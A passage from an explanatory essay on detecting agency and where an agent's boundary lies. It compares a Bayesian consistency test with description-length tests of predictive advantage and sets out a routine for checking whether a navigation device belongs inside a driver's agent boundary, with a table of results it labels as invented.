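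This works only because the planner is fixed. If the analyst could choose any planner, they could combine the constant utility function with a planner that always sends 20°, and the total would again be about 5 bits.

### Consistency and predictive advantage

Unlike tests of predictive advantage, the consistency test of Biehl and Virgo requires the analyst to know already how the machine works. The analyst invents a decision problem with hidden states, signals, actions and rewards, and assigns to each internal state m a belief ψ(m), which gives a probability for each hidden state. This interpretation has to meet two conditions:

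1. When an input arrives, the belief assigned to the machine's next state must be what Bayes' rule gives.
2. The output in state m must be π*(ψ(m)), the best action for that belief.

In their example, taken from a problem with a known solution, the internal state is a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If the number is 0, the machine takes action 1, and under the problem's rules the hidden state then becomes 1 or 2 with equal probability. Signal 1 has a probability of 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. If signal 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, which matches the machine's new internal state.

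The beliefs needn't be true. The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation, so the machine may act well for an imagined world and badly in the real one. This allows an agent to have false beliefs, but it also makes the test easy to pass. For any deterministic machine, we can invent a hidden state that always matches the machine's own state, interpret the machine as certain of it, and assign a reward to whatever output the machine produces in that state. Both conditions then hold, even for the broken thermostat. Biehl and Virgo can accept this because they define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation. But an analyst who wants to know which machines are worth interpreting still needs a penalty for contrived interpretations.

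The consistency test can also be too strict, because it requires the system to follow Bayes' rule exactly and choose the best action every time. The car that left the best route at 2 of 20 junctions fails the test for the goal of reaching the airport, although assuming that goal shortens the description of its behaviour by 14.6 bits. Prediction tests tolerate mistakes, so they suit noisy records. The consistency test suits a machine whose workings are fully known, and it can show what each internal state would mean if the machine were an agent.

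### A routine for checking a boundary

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency only relative to a set of choices: what counts as outside the system, which states count as the same object, two lengths of time, and a policy for maintaining the object. It treats these choices as part of specifying what one is studying, and compares only systems described with the same choices.

An analyst can do the same when testing boundaries, by changing one choice at a time:

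1. Write down the competing boundaries, the variables, the time window, the code and the class of goals before looking at the results. Describe the same complete record under every boundary.
2. Change the variables. Try a finer and a coarser record, and start the search for boundaries from different variables. Ignore a setting that can't express the boundary, as when a record of roads can't separate a driver from her car.
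3. Change the time window. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding. A learner watches how the car responds to each pedal, while an experienced driver simply speeds up.
4. Change the code. Use another language or class of mechanisms, and compare each lead with the bits that the change could add.
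5. Change the class of goals. Include a constant goal, some opposite goals and a plain list of the behaviour, to see whether the favoured goal beats them.
6. Report the lead in every setting, including those in which it disappears.

With three options for each of the four choices, changing one at a time takes 9 analyses. Trying every combination takes 81, but can reveal cases where two changes affect the result only when made together. Counting the settings that produce a given boundary isn't enough, because ten nearly identical codes are hardly better evidence than one.

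The invented results below are for a driver's trip to an airport in an area she doesn't know. They compare a boundary around the driver and her navigation device with a boundary around the driver alone.

| Change | Bits saved by including the device |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Add steering angles to the record | 16 |
| Record a month of driving, mostly her commute | −30 |
| Use a language with no command for finding routes | 19 |
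| Allow goals about the journey, such as avoiding tolls | 12 |

Changing the language makes no difference here because both descriptions contain an agent that finds routes, so both need the same extra definition. It could still change the answer to whether there is an agent at all, because only the description with an agent needs that definition. The device stays inside the agent's boundary when the analyst changes the variables, the language or the goals, but not when the record covers a month. The analyst should therefore report that the device is part of the agent on unfamiliar trips, but that the driver is better described without it on her commute.
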